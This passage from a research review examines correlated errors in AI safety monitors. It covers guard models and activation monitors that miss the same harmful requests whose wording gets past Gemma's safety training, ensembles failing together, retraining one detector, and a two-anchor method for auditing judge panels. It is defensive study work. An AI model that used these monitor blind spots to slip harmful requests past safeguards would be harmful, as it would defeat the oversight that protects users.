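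|---|---|---|---|
| Four guard models | 41–85% | 45–96% | 4–14 points |
| Three monitors of Gemma's activations | 55–57% | 76–79% | 20–23 points |

Both parts of the hypothesis hold here. Every monitor missed a larger share of the requests that got past safety training, and the increase was larger for all three monitors that shared Gemma's representations than for any guard model. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis because it comes from actual misses by real safety classifiers.

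It doesn't isolate the effect of ancestry, however. The activation monitors were much simpler than the guard models and learned from different data. One guard model already missed 85% of all requests, so its miss rate couldn't rise much. A better control would be to train the same simple monitors on the activations of an unrelated chatbot and see whether the rise in miss rate shrinks.

Karne also found a likely common cause. Gemma and the monitors both treat certain features of the wording as signs of harm, even when the aim of the request stays the same. The guard models had this weakness without sharing Gemma's weights, so unrelated models can have the same blind spot if they rely on the same shortcut.

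Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne tested combinations on 344 requests for which the wording decided whether Gemma answered. The best single monitor missed 153 of them, while all seven together missed 184. The group did worse because Karne limited it to flagging 1% of harmless requests in total, so each added monitor meant a stricter threshold for flagging on all of them. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

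Retraining one detector on better examples worked much better than adding detectors with the same weakness. Karne fine-tuned one guard model on the same requests in several wordings, along with harmless requests that varied in the same way. It then caught 89% of new requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. The main drawback was more false alarms on harmless requests containing alarming words, which rose from 0.4% to 9%.

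Some joint failures have a less clear cause. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how often pairs of seven safeguards failed on the same request. No pair did so clearly more often than two runs of one attack both succeeded on the same request without any safeguard. This suggests that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

A second judge can also reveal uncertainty about how unsafe a model was before an intervention, and therefore about how much the intervention achieved. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard rated 252 responses as changing from unsafe to safe after training. A judge based on DeepSeek rated 246 of the new responses as safe, but it also rated 100 of the corresponding original responses as safe, so it found a change from unsafe to safe in only 146 cases.

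### Two anchors with independent errors

Finding an error that every judge shares takes an outside anchor, but a noisy anchor can imitate such an error.

Suppose two judges' errors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the anchor's error, $\eta$, are all unrelated and each have a variance of 1. Subtracting the anchor's score from each judge's score gives apparent errors of $e_1-\eta$ and $e_2-\eta$. Each has a variance of 2, and because both contain $\eta$, their covariance is 1. The judges' errors therefore appear to have a correlation of 0.5 when the true correlation is 0, and the two judges seem equivalent to only 1.33 independent judges.

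Afrin and Shihab remove this effect with two anchors, A and B. They measure the first judge against A and the second against B:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_1-\eta_A,\;e_2-\eta_B)=\operatorname{Cov}(e_1,e_2).$$

The two sides are equal if the anchors' errors average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Comparing one judge with both anchors in the same way gives the variance of that judge's error.

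If the anchors' errors are correlated with each other but not with the judges' errors, the estimate is wrong by the covariance of the anchors' errors. An error that the anchors and judges all share is more dangerous, because subtraction cancels it and the method misses it, however large it is. A toxicity panel could pass this test despite such an error if its anchors had learned from the same labels as the judges.

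Afrin and Shihab recommend using anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate model judge. But one anchor is enough if it is a perfect checker. The second anchor matters most for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness, where no perfect checker exists and the anchors' independence is hardest to establish.

### Audits of real judges

In simulations that met the conditions, the two-anchor estimate was within 0.002 of the true value, but real anchors were less reliable. Afrin and Shihab found that two model judges from different families ranked answers with a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that at least one of the judges must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts.

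A panel of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. That figure may be too low, because the test used a single reward model as the anchor.

Averaging the panel's scores still reduced inflation, but it improved the choice of answers less. When Afrin and Shihab used the panel to choose the best of 32 answers, the chosen answer's score exceeded its measured quality by 33% less than with a single reward model for one answer generator, and by 46% less for another. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%.

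A second audit avoided the noisy anchor by using mathematics problems with known answers. It used 120 test problems with 32 candidate answers each. The candidates came from a very small model that was right only about 3% of the time, so there were few correct answers to find. A panel of five reward models chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, while perfect selection would have achieved 36.7%. The panel beat the average single reward model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. As in Kohli's experiments, no more complex method of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

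Afrin and Shihab also used the two-anchor estimate to derive a guarantee that limits how far the winner's score can mislead. For the mathematics problems, they calculated it from 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017, so the guarantee ruled out nothing beyond what the range of possible scores already did. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.
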